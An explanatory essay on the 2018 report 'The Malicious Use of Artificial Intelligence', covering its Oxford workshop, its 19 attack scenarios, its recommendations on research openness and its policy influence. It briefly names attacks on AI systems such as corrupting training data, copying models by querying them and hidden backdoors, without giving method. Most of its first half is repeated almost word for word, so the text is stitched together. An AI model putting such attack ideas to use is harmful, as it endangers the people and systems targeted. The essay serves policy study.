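# The 2018 report "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence": its workshop, scenarios, recommendations and influence

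## How the Oxford workshop produced the report

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 21 February 2018, Brundage, Avin and colleagues described how people might use artificial intelligence (AI) to do deliberate harm, and what researchers and governments could do about it. Miles Brundage worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford and Shahar Avin at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, two university institutes that studied large-scale threats to humanity. The report had 100 pages and 26 authors from 14 institutions, according to Cussins (2018) in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*. The institutions included the AI company OpenAI, the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and the security company Endgame.

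"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" was written at a time of fast but narrow progress. In about five years, the best image classifiers had gone from roughly 70% correct on a standard test to 98%, past the human benchmark of 95%, and computer-generated faces had become hard to tell from photographs. The report's writers knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. The demonstrations they could point to came from security researchers looking for weaknesses to fix.

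### Two days in February 2017

The report began with a workshop called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", which Brundage and Avin chaired in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Their two institutes organised it with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Participants met under the Chatham House rule, which lets people share what they heard at a meeting but not who said it.

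On the first morning, speakers gave background talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, concentrating on risks they thought others had neglected. In the afternoon the participants split into smaller groups twice, first to discuss areas of security and possible attacks, then to discuss defences. A smaller group came back the next day, agreed that the field needed a research agenda, and voted on which defensive measures seemed useful and tractable, so that the writers would know where to concentrate. Brundage, Avin and others then wrote a draft and sent it to everyone who had attended and to other specialists. The writing took a year, so the report could include a recent example, the face-swapped "deepfake" videos that spread on Reddit in late 2017.

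The vote was on remedies. In their account of the workshop, Brundage and colleagues mention no vote on which attacks were likely, and they give neither the size of the second-day group nor its tally. Elsewhere, the report records a few opinions. Participants thought red teaming (having a group attack a system on purpose to find its flaws) was clearly worth adopting in AI, and many doubted that anyone could prove mathematically that a complex AI system would behave as intended. An outsider cannot otherwise tell who held which view, or how strongly. Brundage and colleagues wrote that they still disagreed on many points, and that not every participant endorsed every finding.

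Appendix A lists 36 participants, including AI researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft, the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson, the autonomous-weapons analyst Paul Scharre, the lawyer Rebecca Crootof, philosophers, political scientists and a venture capitalist. Eleven of the 36 gave FHI or CSER as an affiliation, and none gave a police force, intelligence agency or government department. Sixteen of the report's 26 authors appear on the list. Some of the other ten filled obvious gaps in expertise. Bobby Filar and Hyrum Anderson of Endgame had built machine-learning tools that evade malware detectors, and Thomas Zeitzoff studied social media in political conflict.

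### What the authors left out

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" loosely defines malicious use as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. It covers only technologies that already existed, at least as research demonstrations, or were plausible within five years, by early 2023. Somebody also had to be using AI, or subverting another party's AI system, to undermine someone's security, so accidents did not count. The report excludes indirect harms such as mass unemployment, and what it calls system-level threats, which arise among actors who mean no harm. For example, companies or states might cut corners on safety because they are racing one another, or a conflict might run out of control because autonomous weapons react too fast. The report calls these threats "real, important, and urgent" but leaves them to others.

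That last exclusion ruled out what some people at the workshop considered the biggest threat of all, the concentration of power in the organisations that control AI. Brundage and colleagues record this view in Appendix B, in a passage about access to AI services, and set the threat aside as systemic. They also drew the line a little unevenly. They included a government that uses AI to watch and silence its critics, and gave it a story of its own, but excluded a company that comes to dominate public life through ordinary commercial success. Because of this exclusion, the report's list of dangers should not be read as the workshop's ranking of them.

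### From properties of AI to kinds of attack

The scenarios were based partly on reasoning, not just imagination. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" first describes six properties of AI that bear on security, then uses them to work out what changes in attacks to expect.

| Property | The authors' illustration | What follows for attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Dual use: one capability serves good and harmful ends | A drone that delivers parcels differs little from one that delivers explosives | Ordinary progress in AI equips attackers too |
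| Efficiency and scalability: a trained system works faster or more cheaply than a person, and more computing power or more copies multiply its output | One face-recognition system can watch many camera feeds | More people can afford an attack, repeat it more often and aim it at more targets |
| Performance beyond human ability | Imitating a particular voice; steering every drone in a swarm | Attacks become possible that nobody could carry out by hand |
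| Anonymity and psychological distance | An assassin with an autonomous weapon need not be present or see the victim | More people may be willing to attack, and tracing them is harder |
| Rapid diffusion | Other researchers reproduce many new algorithms within days or weeks | Techniques reach people who could not have invented them |
| Unsolved weaknesses in AI systems | A few altered pixels can make a car's software misread a stop sign | The victim's own AI becomes a way in |

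From these they derived three effects that would follow if nobody built adequate defences in time. Existing threats would expand, new threats would appear, and the typical attack would become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to attribute and more likely to exploit flaws in AI.

The argument that attacks will become more effective rests on a trade-off that attackers face today, and phishing is the clearest example. Phishing tricks people with a message that looks trustworthy. In spear phishing, the attacker researches the victim and tailors the message. Tailored messages work better but take skilled labour, so attackers have had to choose between sending many poor messages and a few good ones.

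In an invented example, an attacker has time to send either 100,000 generic emails, of which 0.01% succeed, or 100 tailored ones, of which 10% succeed. Either way there are 10 victims. If software could tailor the emails without taking extra time, the attacker could send 100,000 tailored emails and, at the same 10% success rate, reach 10,000 victims.

The thousandfold increase assumes that the machine's messages are as persuasive as a skilled person's. The attacker would gain even if they were less persuasive. At a success rate of 1%, there would still be 1,000 victims, a hundred times the old figure. The example also assumes, less plausibly, that recipients and mail providers don't adapt. Recipients grow wary, and mail providers can use AI to filter messages on the same scale at which attackers send them, a point Brundage and colleagues make about spam filters. The example therefore shows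 that the pressure on defenders would increase, but gives little indication of the eventual number of victims.

### Nineteen attacks and four stories

The scenarios proper are short descriptions of attacks, 19 of them, sorted into three domains.

Eight of the scenarios concern digital security. Attackers might use AI to write personalized phishing messages, find flaws in software, direct a hack as it unfolds, flood a website with human-like traffic, handle routine criminal tasks such as talking to ransom victims, or identify the victims most able to pay. They might also corrupt the data used to train someone else's system, or copy a company's private model by sending it questions and studying the answers.

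"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" lists five threats to physical security. Terrorists might turn commercial drones or driverless cars into weapons. Automation might let unskilled people carry out attacks that normally take skill, such as hitting a distant target with a self-aiming rifle. One person might launch many armed drones at once. Robots might attack as a coordinated swarm. Attackers might also be far away or long gone when the attack takes place.

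Three of the six political items are state surveillance of dissidents, fabricated videos of leaders, and messages written to sway individual voters. The other three are campaigns to find influential people and bribe or deceive them, the use of noise to drown out true information, and the manipulation of what online platforms show their users.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" illustrates four of the attacks with short fictional stories. In one, an administrator named Jackie, who manages a security robot and likes model trains, opens a brochure for a train set. An AI system had predicted from her online profile that it would tempt her. The brochure contains malware, which thieves use to get her password. In another, criminals use AI-assisted bug-hunting to keep supplying ransomware called WannaLaugh with new exploits. It infects hundreds of millions of devices, and the countermeasure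 that stops it ruins millions more. In the third, a cleaning robot joins a ministry's robots in a car park, works alongside them, recognises the finance minister and explodes. In the last, a man rants online about corruption and orders materials for a protest. A police officer then visits him at work because a prediction system has flagged him.

In most of these scenarios, AI does only part of the work. A human freelancer writes the malware used against Jackie, and an ordinary bomb kills the minister. This makes the scenarios more believable as near-term possibilities, but also harder to check, because an investigator might not be able to tell which part of an attack AI had carried out.

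### How far to trust the method

Brundage and colleagues wrote that the scenarios were "not intended to be definitive forecasts". Some might prove technically impossible in five years, some were already happening on a small scale, and other people would surely invent attacks that were not on the list. But a scenario can expose a gap while there is still time to close it. Cussins, writing for the Future of Life Institute, which had helped to fund the work, gives the example of the cleaning robot used in the assassination. In the story, the police trace the robot to a shop in Potsdam, find that the buyer paid cash, and have no further leads. This suggests a rule that owners must register such robots, an inference that doesn't depend on who makes it or on how probable the assassination is.

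A ministry with a budget for three defences needs to know which of the 19 attacks are most likely and most damaging, but the report gives no probabilities for them. Nobody can later score the list as a forecast either, because it would not be wrong if an attack on it never occurred.

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) proposes judging a possible misuse in three stages. Testers find out whether a given system can do the harmful thing at all (plausibility), researchers measure how well it does it compared with other methods, including human effort (performance), and investigators look for people actually doing it (observed use). Asking experts what might go wrong comes before all three, at "stage zero", and supplies the items to be tested. Most of the Oxford scenarios, such as the exploding cleaning robot, belong at stage zero, but a few had got further by 2018. Automated spear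 phishing, for example, had experimental support, because researchers at the security company ZeroFox had already built a program that wrote tailored messages on Twitter and drew a high rate of clicks.

Imagining attacks may also make people overestimate how likely they are. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for scoring the predictions of political experts, tested this by taking experts through the kind of scenario exercise that consultants sell to businesses. The economist Bryan Caplan summarised the results in *Mind Wide Open* (Bet On It, first published on Econlib in 2006). Before the exercise, the probabilities that experts gave to all the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they must. Afterwards, the average expert on Canada's future gave probabilities that added up to 158%. The experts also raised their estimates for things that did not happen. Open-minded specialists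 in the topic, whom one would normally want to take part, made the largest errors.

Tetlock's explanation was that detail makes a story more persuasive. Each added detail makes the story easier to picture but can only make it less probable. WannaLaugh requires at least five things to go right for the criminals: better bug-hunting tools, their adoption by gangs, many unpatched devices, rapid spread, and victims who pay. If each had a 50% chance once the previous ones had happened (again an invented figure), the chance of all five would be about 3%.

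It is uncertain how much of this applies to the Oxford workshop. The 158% total was an error only because Canada could have just one future, whereas all 19 attacks could happen, so their probabilities can add up to more than 100%. The finding about inflated estimates for events that never happened applies more directly, since the workshop asked specialists to picture attacks. The authors published no estimates from before or after the workshop, so nobody can check whether it had this effect.

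Defenders of scenarios can point to *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020), which cites older research in which readers rejected predictions that did not match their own, though they would accept the same events from history. If people start out dismissing the unfamiliar, pushing them to take it seriously may correct one error while risking another. Practice with numbers also seems to help. In a later forecasting tournament, forecasters received under an hour of training a year, either in probabilistic reasoning or in developing scenarios, and the scenario training included the rule that the probabilities of all options must add up to 100%. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, counts this training as a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their judgement. The Oxford organisers could easily have asked participants for probabilities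 before and after the breakout sessions, and I guess that a modern organiser would.

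## How the Oxford workshop produced the report

On 21 February 2018, Brundage, Avin and colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how people might use artificial intelligence (AI) to do deliberate harm and what researchers and governments could do about it. Miles Brundage worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford and Shahar Avin at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, two university institutes that studied large-scale threats to humanity. According to Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, the report ran to 100 pages and had 26 authors from 14 institutions. The institutions included the AI company OpenAI, the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and the security company Endgame.

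They wrote the report when AI was progressing quickly but narrowly. In about five years the best image classifiers had gone from roughly 70% correct on a standard test to 98%, past the human benchmark of 95%, and computer-generated faces had become hard to tell from photographs. They knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. The demonstrations they could cite came from security researchers looking for weaknesses to fix.

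### Two days in February 2017

The report began with a workshop called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", which Brundage and Avin chaired in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Their institutes organised it with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Participants met under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard at a meeting but not reveal who said it.

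The first day began with background talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics that focused on underexplored risks. In the afternoon the participants split into smaller groups twice, first to discuss areas of security and possible attacks, then to discuss defences. A smaller group returned the next day, agreed that the field needed a research agenda, and voted on which defensive measures seemed useful and tractable, so that the writers would know which to focus on. Brundage, Avin and others then wrote a draft and sent it to everyone who had attended and to other specialists. The report was published a year after the workshop, so it could include the recent example of "deepfakes", the face-swapped videos that spread on Reddit in late 2017.

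The second-day group voted on remedies. In their account of the workshop, Brundage and colleagues do not give the group's size or the tally, and they mention no vote on which attacks were likely. Elsewhere in the report, they say that participants thought red teaming (having a group attack a system to find its flaws) was clearly worth importing into AI, and that participants voiced substantial doubt that anyone could prove mathematically that a complex AI system would behave as intended. Otherwise, an outsider cannot tell who held which view, or how strongly. Brundage and colleagues wrote that they still disagreed with one another on many points, and that not every participant necessarily endorsed every finding.

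Appendix A lists 36 workshop participants. They included AI researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft, the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson, the autonomous-weapons analyst Paul Scharre, the lawyer Rebecca Crootof, philosophers, political scientists and a venture capitalist. Eleven gave FHI or CSER as an affiliation, and none gave a police force, an intelligence agency or a government department. Sixteen of the report's 26 authors are on the list. Some of the other ten filled obvious gaps in expertise. Bobby Filar and Hyrum Anderson of Endgame had built machine-learning tools that evade malware detectors, and Thomas Zeitzoff studied social media in political conflict.

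### What the authors left out

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" defined malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. It considered only technologies that already existed, at least as research demonstrations, or were plausible within five years, by early 2023. Somebody also had to be using AI, or subverting another party's AI system, with the aim of undermining someone's security, so accidents did not count. The report excluded indirect harms such as mass unemployment. It also excluded system-level threats, which arise among actors who mean no harm. For example, competitors might cut corners on safety because they are racing one another, or a conflict might run out of control because autonomous weapons react too fast. The report called these threats "real, important, and urgent" and left them for further study.

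That last exclusion ruled out what some people at the workshop considered the biggest threat of all, the concentration of power in the organisations that control AI. Brundage and colleagues record this view in Appendix B, in a passage about access to AI services, but set the threat aside as systemic. The report's list of dangers is therefore not the workshop's ranking of them. The report's scope is also a little uneven, because it includes a government that uses AI to watch and silence its critics but not a company that comes to dominate public life through ordinary commercial success.

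### From properties of AI to kinds of attack

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" describes six properties of AI that bear on security and uses them to work out what changes in attacks to expect. Its scenarios are based partly on this analysis.

| Property | The authors' illustration | What follows for attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Dual use: one capability serves good and harmful ends | A drone that delivers parcels may differ little from one that delivers explosives | Ordinary progress in AI equips attackers too |
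| Efficiency and scalability: a trained system works faster or more cheaply than a person, and more computing power or more copies multiply its output | One face-recognition system can watch many camera feeds | More people can afford an attack, repeat it more often and aim it at more targets |
| Performance beyond human ability | Imitating a particular voice; steering every drone in a swarm | Attacks become possible that nobody could carry out by hand |
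| Anonymity and psychological distance | An assassin with an autonomous weapon need not be present or see the victim | More people may be willing to attack, and tracing them is harder |
| Rapid diffusion | Other researchers reproduce many new algorithms within days or weeks | Techniques reach people who could not have invented them |
| Unsolved weaknesses in AI systems | A few altered pixels can make a car's software misread a stop sign | The victim's own AI becomes a way in |

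From these they derived three effects that would follow if nobody built adequate defences in time: existing threats would expand, new threats would appear, and the typical attack would become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to attribute and more likely to exploit flaws in AI.

The argument for greater effectiveness depends on a trade-off between quantity and quality, and phishing is the best example. Phishing tricks people with a message that looks trustworthy. In spear phishing, the attacker researches the victim and tailors the message. Tailoring works better but takes skilled labour, so attackers have had to choose between many poor messages and a few good ones.

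Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an attacker has time to send either 100,000 generic emails, of which 0.01% succeed, or 100 tailored ones, of which 10% succeed. Either way there are 10 victims. If software can do the tailoring without adding any time, the attacker can send 100,000 tailored emails, and at the same 10% success rate there are 10,000 victims.

The thousandfold jump depends on the machine's messages being as persuasive as a skilled person's. The attacker would gain even if they were less persuasive, since a 1% success rate would still produce 1,000 victims, a hundred times the old figure. The example also makes a shakier assumption, that recipients and mail providers won't adapt. Recipients may grow wary, and providers can use AI to filter messages on the same scale as attackers send them, as Brundage and colleagues point out about spam filters. The example shows that defenders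 would face more pressure, but it can't predict the eventual number of victims.

### Nineteen attacks and four stories

The scenarios proper are short descriptions of attacks, 19 of them, which the authors sorted into three domains.

Eight of the scenarios concern digital security. Attackers might use AI to write lures tailored to each victim, find flaws in software, direct a hack as it unfolds, flood a website with automated visitors that behave like people, handle routine criminal tasks such as talking to ransom victims, or pick out the victims most willing and able to pay. They might also corrupt the data used to train someone else's system, or copy a company's private model by sending it inputs and studying the outputs.

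Under physical security, the authors listed five threats. Terrorists might turn commercial drones or driverless cars into weapons. Automation might let unskilled people do things that normally take skill, such as long-range marksmanship with a self-aiming rifle. One person might launch many armed drones at once. Robots might attack as a coordinated swarm. Attackers might be far away or long gone when the attack takes place.

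The six political items are state surveillance of dissidents, fabricated videos of leaders, messages written to sway individual voters, campaigns to find influential people and bribe or deceive them, floods of noise that bury true information, and manipulation of what online platforms show their users.

Four fictional scenarios accompany the list. In the first, an AI system works out from the online profile of Jackie, an administrator who manages a security robot and likes model trains, that a brochure for a train set would tempt her. She opens the brochure, which carries malware, and thieves get her password. In the second, criminals use AI-assisted bug-hunting to keep adding new exploits to ransomware called WannaLaugh. It infects hundreds of millions of devices, and the countermeasure that stops it ruins millions more. In the third, a cleaning robot joins a ministry's own robots and works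 alongside them until it recognises the finance minister and explodes. In the fourth, a man rants online about corruption and orders materials for a protest, and a police officer visits him at work because the officer's prediction system has flagged him.

AI does only part of the work in these scenarios. A human freelancer writes the malware used against Jackie, and an ordinary bomb kills the minister. This makes the scenarios more believable as near-term possibilities, but also harder to check, because an investigator who found such an attack might not be able to tell which part AI had done.

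### How far to trust the method

Brundage and colleagues wrote that the scenarios were "not intended to be definitive forecasts". Some might prove technically impossible in five years, some were already happening on a small scale, and other people would surely invent attacks that were not on the list. A scenario can still expose a gap while there is time to close it. Cussins gives the example of the cleaning robot used in an assassination. In the story, the police trace the robot to a shop in Potsdam, but the buyer paid cash and they have no further leads, which suggests a rule that owners must register such robots. Cussins was writing for the Future of Life Institute, which had helped to fund the work, but the inference does not depend on who makes it or on knowing how probable the assassination is.

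A ministry with a budget for three defences needs to know which of the 19 attacks are most likely and most damaging, but the report gives no probabilities for them. Nobody can later score the list as a forecast either, because an attack that never occurs wouldn't make it wrong.

In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) propose judging a possible misuse in three stages. Testers find out whether a given system can do the harmful thing at all (plausibility), researchers measure how well it does it compared with other methods, including human effort (performance), and investigators look for people actually doing it (observed use). Asking experts what might go wrong is an earlier step, which Goldstein and Sastry call stage zero, and it supplies the candidates for testing. Most of the Oxford scenarios, including the exploding cleaning robot, belong at stage zero. A few had got further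 by 2018. Researchers at the security company ZeroFox had already built a program that wrote tailored messages on Twitter and drew a high rate of clicks, so there was experimental evidence for automated spear phishing.

Imagining attacks may also make people overestimate how likely they are. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for scoring the predictions of political experts, tested whether scenario exercises have this effect by taking experts through the kind that consultants sell to businesses. The economist Bryan Caplan summarised the results in *Mind Wide Open*, published on Econlib in 2006 and later on Bet On It. Before the exercise, the probabilities that experts gave to all the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average expert on Canada's future gave probabilities that added up to 158%. The experts also raised their estimates for events that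 then did not happen. Open-minded specialists in the topic under discussion, whom one would normally want to take part, made the largest errors.

Tetlock attributed this to vivid, plausible detail crowding out the alternatives. Each added detail makes a story easier to picture but can only make it less probable. WannaLaugh requires at least five things to go right for the criminals: better bug-hunting tools, their adoption by gangs, a mass of unpatched devices, rapid spread, and victims who pay. If each had a 50% chance given the ones before it (again an invented figure), the chance of all five happening would be about 3%.

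It is uncertain how much of this applies to the Oxford workshop. The 158% total was an error because only one of Canada's possible futures could happen, whereas all 19 attacks could happen, so their probabilities can add up to more than 100%. The finding about inflated estimates for events that never happened applies more directly, because the workshop asked specialists to imagine attacks. The authors published no estimates from before or after the workshop, so nobody can check whether it had this effect.

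In defence of scenarios, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, cite older research in which readers rejected predictions that did not match their own, though they would accept the same events once they had happened. If people start out dismissing the unfamiliar, a scenario that pushes them to take it seriously may correct that error while risking another. Careful use of probabilities also seems to help. In a later forecasting tournament, forecasters received less than an hour of training a year in either probabilistic reasoning or developing scenarios, and the scenario training included the rule that the probabilities of all options must add up to 100%. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, counts this as a rare case in which training people to overcome their biases improved their judgement. The Oxford organisers could have collected probabilities before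 and after the breakout sessions with little effort.

Other participants would probably have produced a different list, though it is hard to say how much better or worse. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues examined judgements experts made in 1988 and 1997 about risks over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons, but not on changes to national borders. Expertise may therefore have mattered more in some of the workshop's three domains than in others, and no one knew in advance which. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (2024), Avin cites the Oxford workshop as an example of a focused study across disciplines, a type he credits with more depth than a survey and more diversity than work within one field. He also warns of groupthink,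 conservatism, and a choice of topic or participants so narrow that the view becomes partial. Groupthink is a fair concern here because almost a third of the participants came from two like-minded institutes. Sending the draft to outsiders was only a partial remedy, since outsiders who comment on a finished list tend to work within it.

### Adversaries and role-play

Four days after the Oxford meeting ended, Avin and CSER's director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, were chairing sessions at a similar event at Arizona State University, according to CSER's *Envisioning and Addressing Adverse AI Outcomes*. The university's Origins Project ran it from 24 to 26 February 2017. About 40 scientists, security experts and policy specialists took part, and the event received money from Elon Musk and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to the University of Michigan's *AI: What could possibly go wrong?*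 (2017). Participants brought their own scenarios, including the manipulation of a stock market and the hacking of self-driving cars, and split into attackers and defenders to play them out. In Oxford, participants had discussed attacks in one session and defences in the next. Having a team defend against each attack is a harder test, because an attack that seems devastating when described may fail when someone tries to stop it.

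Avin went on to develop a role-play game with Ross Gruetzemacher and James Fox. Players act as presidents, ministers, company heads and laboratory directors, negotiating and taking public and secret actions over turns that each represent a year or two. By 2020 they had run over 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants. Avin and colleagues cite experiments in which both experts and novices predicted the outcomes of conflicts badly when told to imagine themselves in the other side's position, but much better when they acted out the roles together. No one has evidence this good for the Oxford format, but the experiments concern decisions in a conflict, and role-play cannot settle whether software will be able to find bugs or imitate a voice in five years. The designers also concede that their game favours the viewpoint of powerful actors and assumes rapid technical progress, and that outcomes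 in its early form depended heavily on the facilitator's own view of the world.

The game, now called Intelligence Rising, typically has four teams and lasts four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) reported on 43 games played over four years in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. One of their main findings was that races to develop AI are destabilising, a system-level threat of the kind that the 2018 report excluded from its scope.

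## What the report recommended and what was taken up

Brundage and colleagues made four recommendations:

1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to investigate, prevent and mitigate malicious uses of AI.
2. AI researchers and engineers should take the dual-use nature of their work seriously. They should let the possibility of misuse influence their research priorities and norms, and approach the relevant people when they can foresee a harmful application.
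3. The AI community should identify best practices in fields that have more mature ways of handling dual-use problems, such as computer security, and import them where they apply.
4. The community should bring a wider range of stakeholders and specialists into the discussion, including the general public.

The first two recommendations respond to a worry that workshop participants raised. Policymakers who lack technical understanding may write bad rules, and researchers may avoid the subject of misuse for fear that it will tarnish their field, cost them funding or bring premature regulation. If researchers stay away, officials legislate without them, and a clumsy law then makes researchers more afraid of attracting officials' attention.

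Brundage and colleagues qualified their first recommendation by adding that policymakers should not impede research unless the benefits justify doing so. They cited export controls on cryptography as a cautionary example. Like AI, cryptography consists of algorithms that run on ordinary computers and have many legitimate uses, so governments might apply the same controls to AI by default. The authors thought this might well be an approach to avoid.

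The authors called their work exploratory and preferred to point out areas for investigation. They listed 18 items in four priority research areas. Their four recommendations do not specify which laws governments should pass or which papers laboratories should withhold.

| Research area | Items |
|---|---|
| Learning from and with the cybersecurity community | Red teaming; formal verification (mathematical proof that a system has a given property); confidential reporting of flaws in AI systems; forecasting of capabilities that matter for security; security-testing tools; secure hardware |
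| Exploring different openness models | Risk assessment before publication; central access licensing; selective sharing; lessons from other dual-use technologies |
| Promoting a culture of responsibility | Education; ethical statements and standards; whistleblowing measures; more balanced narratives about AI |
| Developing technological and policy solutions | Privacy protection; shared AI-based defences; monitoring of hardware, talent, code and data; other laws and regulations |

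Seventeen of the 18 items are questions. For example, the report asks how well whistleblower protection has worked in other fields and how, if at all, it might help with AI. A government that later protected whistleblowers would therefore have been answering a question from the report rather than following its advice. The exception is red teaming, which the report says should be a priority for AI developers, especially in critical systems.

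### The openness proposals

In 2018 machine-learning researchers published a large share of their new work, often with the code. Brundage and colleagues accepted that this helped researchers build on one another's results, but asked whether it should apply to every result. They described a scale of openness that runs from a vague description of what a system achieved, through pseudocode (a simplified outline of the program), to the source code, trained model and tutorials. The more a group shares, the less skill and computing power others need to reproduce the work. A group can also publish code without the settings that make it work well, or withhold one component. Withholding material reduces the risk of misuse, but it also slows research and hinders legitimate users.

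Pre-publication risk assessment means judging what harm a capability could do if it were widely available, and then deciding how much, if anything, to publish. Computer-security researchers already do this, often by publishing a proof of concept instead of a working exploit. The authors' example for AI was software that imitates a particular person's voice, which the company Lyrebird was reportedly about to offer. Fraudsters could use it, but so could security testers checking whether an organisation's staff would be fooled. The authors imagined institutions that would hold a result back until safeguards existed, while still crediting the researchers for getting there first. They thought the effect on research would depend on how often results were restricted. Restricting a handful of papers, as in biotechnology, might do little damage, but routine restriction would require new institutions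 to balance everyone's interests.

Under central access licensing, people use a model on its owner's computers and never receive the underlying code. The owner can limit how fast anyone uses it, forbid malicious use in the terms and sue violators. It could also make bulk use expensive enough that mass phishing becomes unprofitable. But licensing also prevents well-meaning researchers from examining the technology, and an attacker may still copy the model by querying it. It concentrates power in the owner, whose staff might misuse the system or hide a backdoor in it. The arrangement works only while outsiders cannot build an equivalent.

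Selective sharing gives a risky capability only to people or organisations that meet set criteria, such as good information security or consent to random inspections. Companies already exchange information about cyberattacks in groups of this kind. Members could study a potentially hazardous tool together, which keeps some of the benefit of open publication, and release it if they found no danger. The report left the proposal's drawbacks as an open question. In an Observer column, *The Need for an Intelligent Debate About Artificial Intelligence*, Malik (2018) argued that confining some research findings to a select few people and institutions might itself lead to a form of dystopia.

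A company could also cite concern about misuse to justify any of the three when its real motive is commercial competition, and Brundage and colleagues warned against this. They noted that people who withheld AI results at the time usually did so to protect intellectual property. They wanted anyone who adopted the new practices to give their reasons publicly so that others could evaluate them, and they pointed to biologists' debate over experiments that make organisms more dangerous in order to study them. This is a weak safeguard, because outsiders often cannot check a company's reasons without seeing what it has withheld.

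The authors expected restrictions on code to hinder mainly less capable attackers, since well-resourced ones could still obtain it by espionage. OpenAI tried some of these ideas a year later with its language model GPT-2.

### Reception in 2018

Brundage and colleagues said that hundreds of news outlets covered the report. They also listed praise from Rory Stewart, then a British justice minister; Major General Mick Ryan of the Australian Defence College; and Tom Dietterich, a former president of the main professional association for AI researchers. Simonite's (2018) Wired article, *Why Artificial Intelligence Researchers Should Be More Paranoid*, stressed the second recommendation, that the people who had profited from the AI boom should pay more attention to the moral burdens of their work. Gizmodo's *New Report on Emerging AI Risks Paints a Grim Future* gives five recommendations rather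 than four, and the extra one is to develop ethical frameworks.

Ilia Kolochenko, head of the security company High-Tech Bridge, told Gizmodo that the report overstated the risks. Criminals already used simple machine learning, he said, but they succeeded because organisations neglected basic security. Developing AI took a long investment that criminals could not usually afford, and defenders were using it too. He expected no substantial new risk in the digital domain for at least five years. The journalist replied that this was too optimistic. The report's argument about diffusion is a better reply, since criminals need not pay to develop a technique that somebody else has published. Kolochenko's point about basic security is harder to answer, because an organisation that leaves known flaws unpatched is in danger with or without AI.

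Malik welcomed the authors' attention to existing technology, in contrast to apocalyptic warnings about superintelligence, but thought they blamed machines too much. He argued that Photoshop had existed for 30 years and the public had learned to be sceptical of photographs. In his view, fake news spread because society had fragmented and people accepted stories that fitted their worldview. He also argued that a human bomber could blow up a minister, as the cleaning robot does in one of the report's scenarios, if nobody checked the building for explosives.

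Malik is right that a search for explosives would stop both bombers, but the comparison omits that an attacker who uses a robot doesn't have to die or even be there. Malik also treated selective sharing as something the authors advocated, when they had only asked whether it could work. They invited this misreading by urging people elsewhere in the report to start analysing new openness models immediately and, where appropriate, experimenting with them.

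*What's missing from the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence report?* (2018), a blog post, made the more basic objection that the report relied on the word "plausible" and barely defined it, whereas security professionals define risk as probability multiplied by impact. This is a fair criticism of the scenarios. The post less fairly described three of the four recommendations as requests for more priority, and perhaps more money, for AI-related research. The recommendations concern cooperation, conduct and practices borrowed from other fields, although the report's authors said elsewhere that extra public and private funding would help.

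### Evidence of influence on policy

The strongest evidence that the report influenced later developments is a citation, because it proves that somebody knew of the report. The involvement of the same people is weaker evidence. It shows how the report's ideas could have spread, but those people may have contributed the ideas independently of the report. The weakest evidence is that a practice appeared after the report, since it may have developed independently.

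The House of Lords committee on AI published its findings less than two months after "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence". *AI in the UK* (2018) cites the earlier report only in a footnote to a description of an imaginary day in the near future, in which the reader receives a fake email that copies a partner's writing style. On automated spear phishing, the chapter on criminal misuse instead cites written evidence from the Future of Humanity Institute.

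On 16 November 2017, three months before the report appeared, members of the committee visited Cambridge. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Shahar Avin, who both co-wrote the report, briefed them on "bad actors" in AI with a colleague, Martina Kunz. They said that AI could let hackers personalise attacks on a much greater scale, and that researchers should consider all the uses of their work, not only the ones they hoped for. Researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence also told the visitors that about 1% of AI research on applications with a high risk of misuse should stay unpublished. The committee does not name the person who gave this figure or explain how they arrived at it.

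Another witness, Mark Briers of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, agreed that researchers had a duty to prevent obvious misuse, but preferred principles and guidelines to fixed rules. The House of Lords committee recommended that universities and research councils fund AI researchers only if their applications showed how others might misuse the work and what the applicants would do to prevent it. This went further than Brundage and colleagues, who had asked researchers to think about misuse but had not proposed to make funding depend on it.

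Little seems to have changed as a result. The UK Government's reply, *AI in the UK* (2018), came out on 28 June. According to the reply, the public research funder UKRI agreed with the recommendation but would rely on its existing processes: ethical questions in peer review and, where appropriate, a framework for responsible research. UKRI announced no new requirement. The committee, which the report's authors had helped to inform, had also expressed surprise that the government's interim cybersecurity strategy mentioned the opportunities of AI but not its risks. Ministers promised to consider this.

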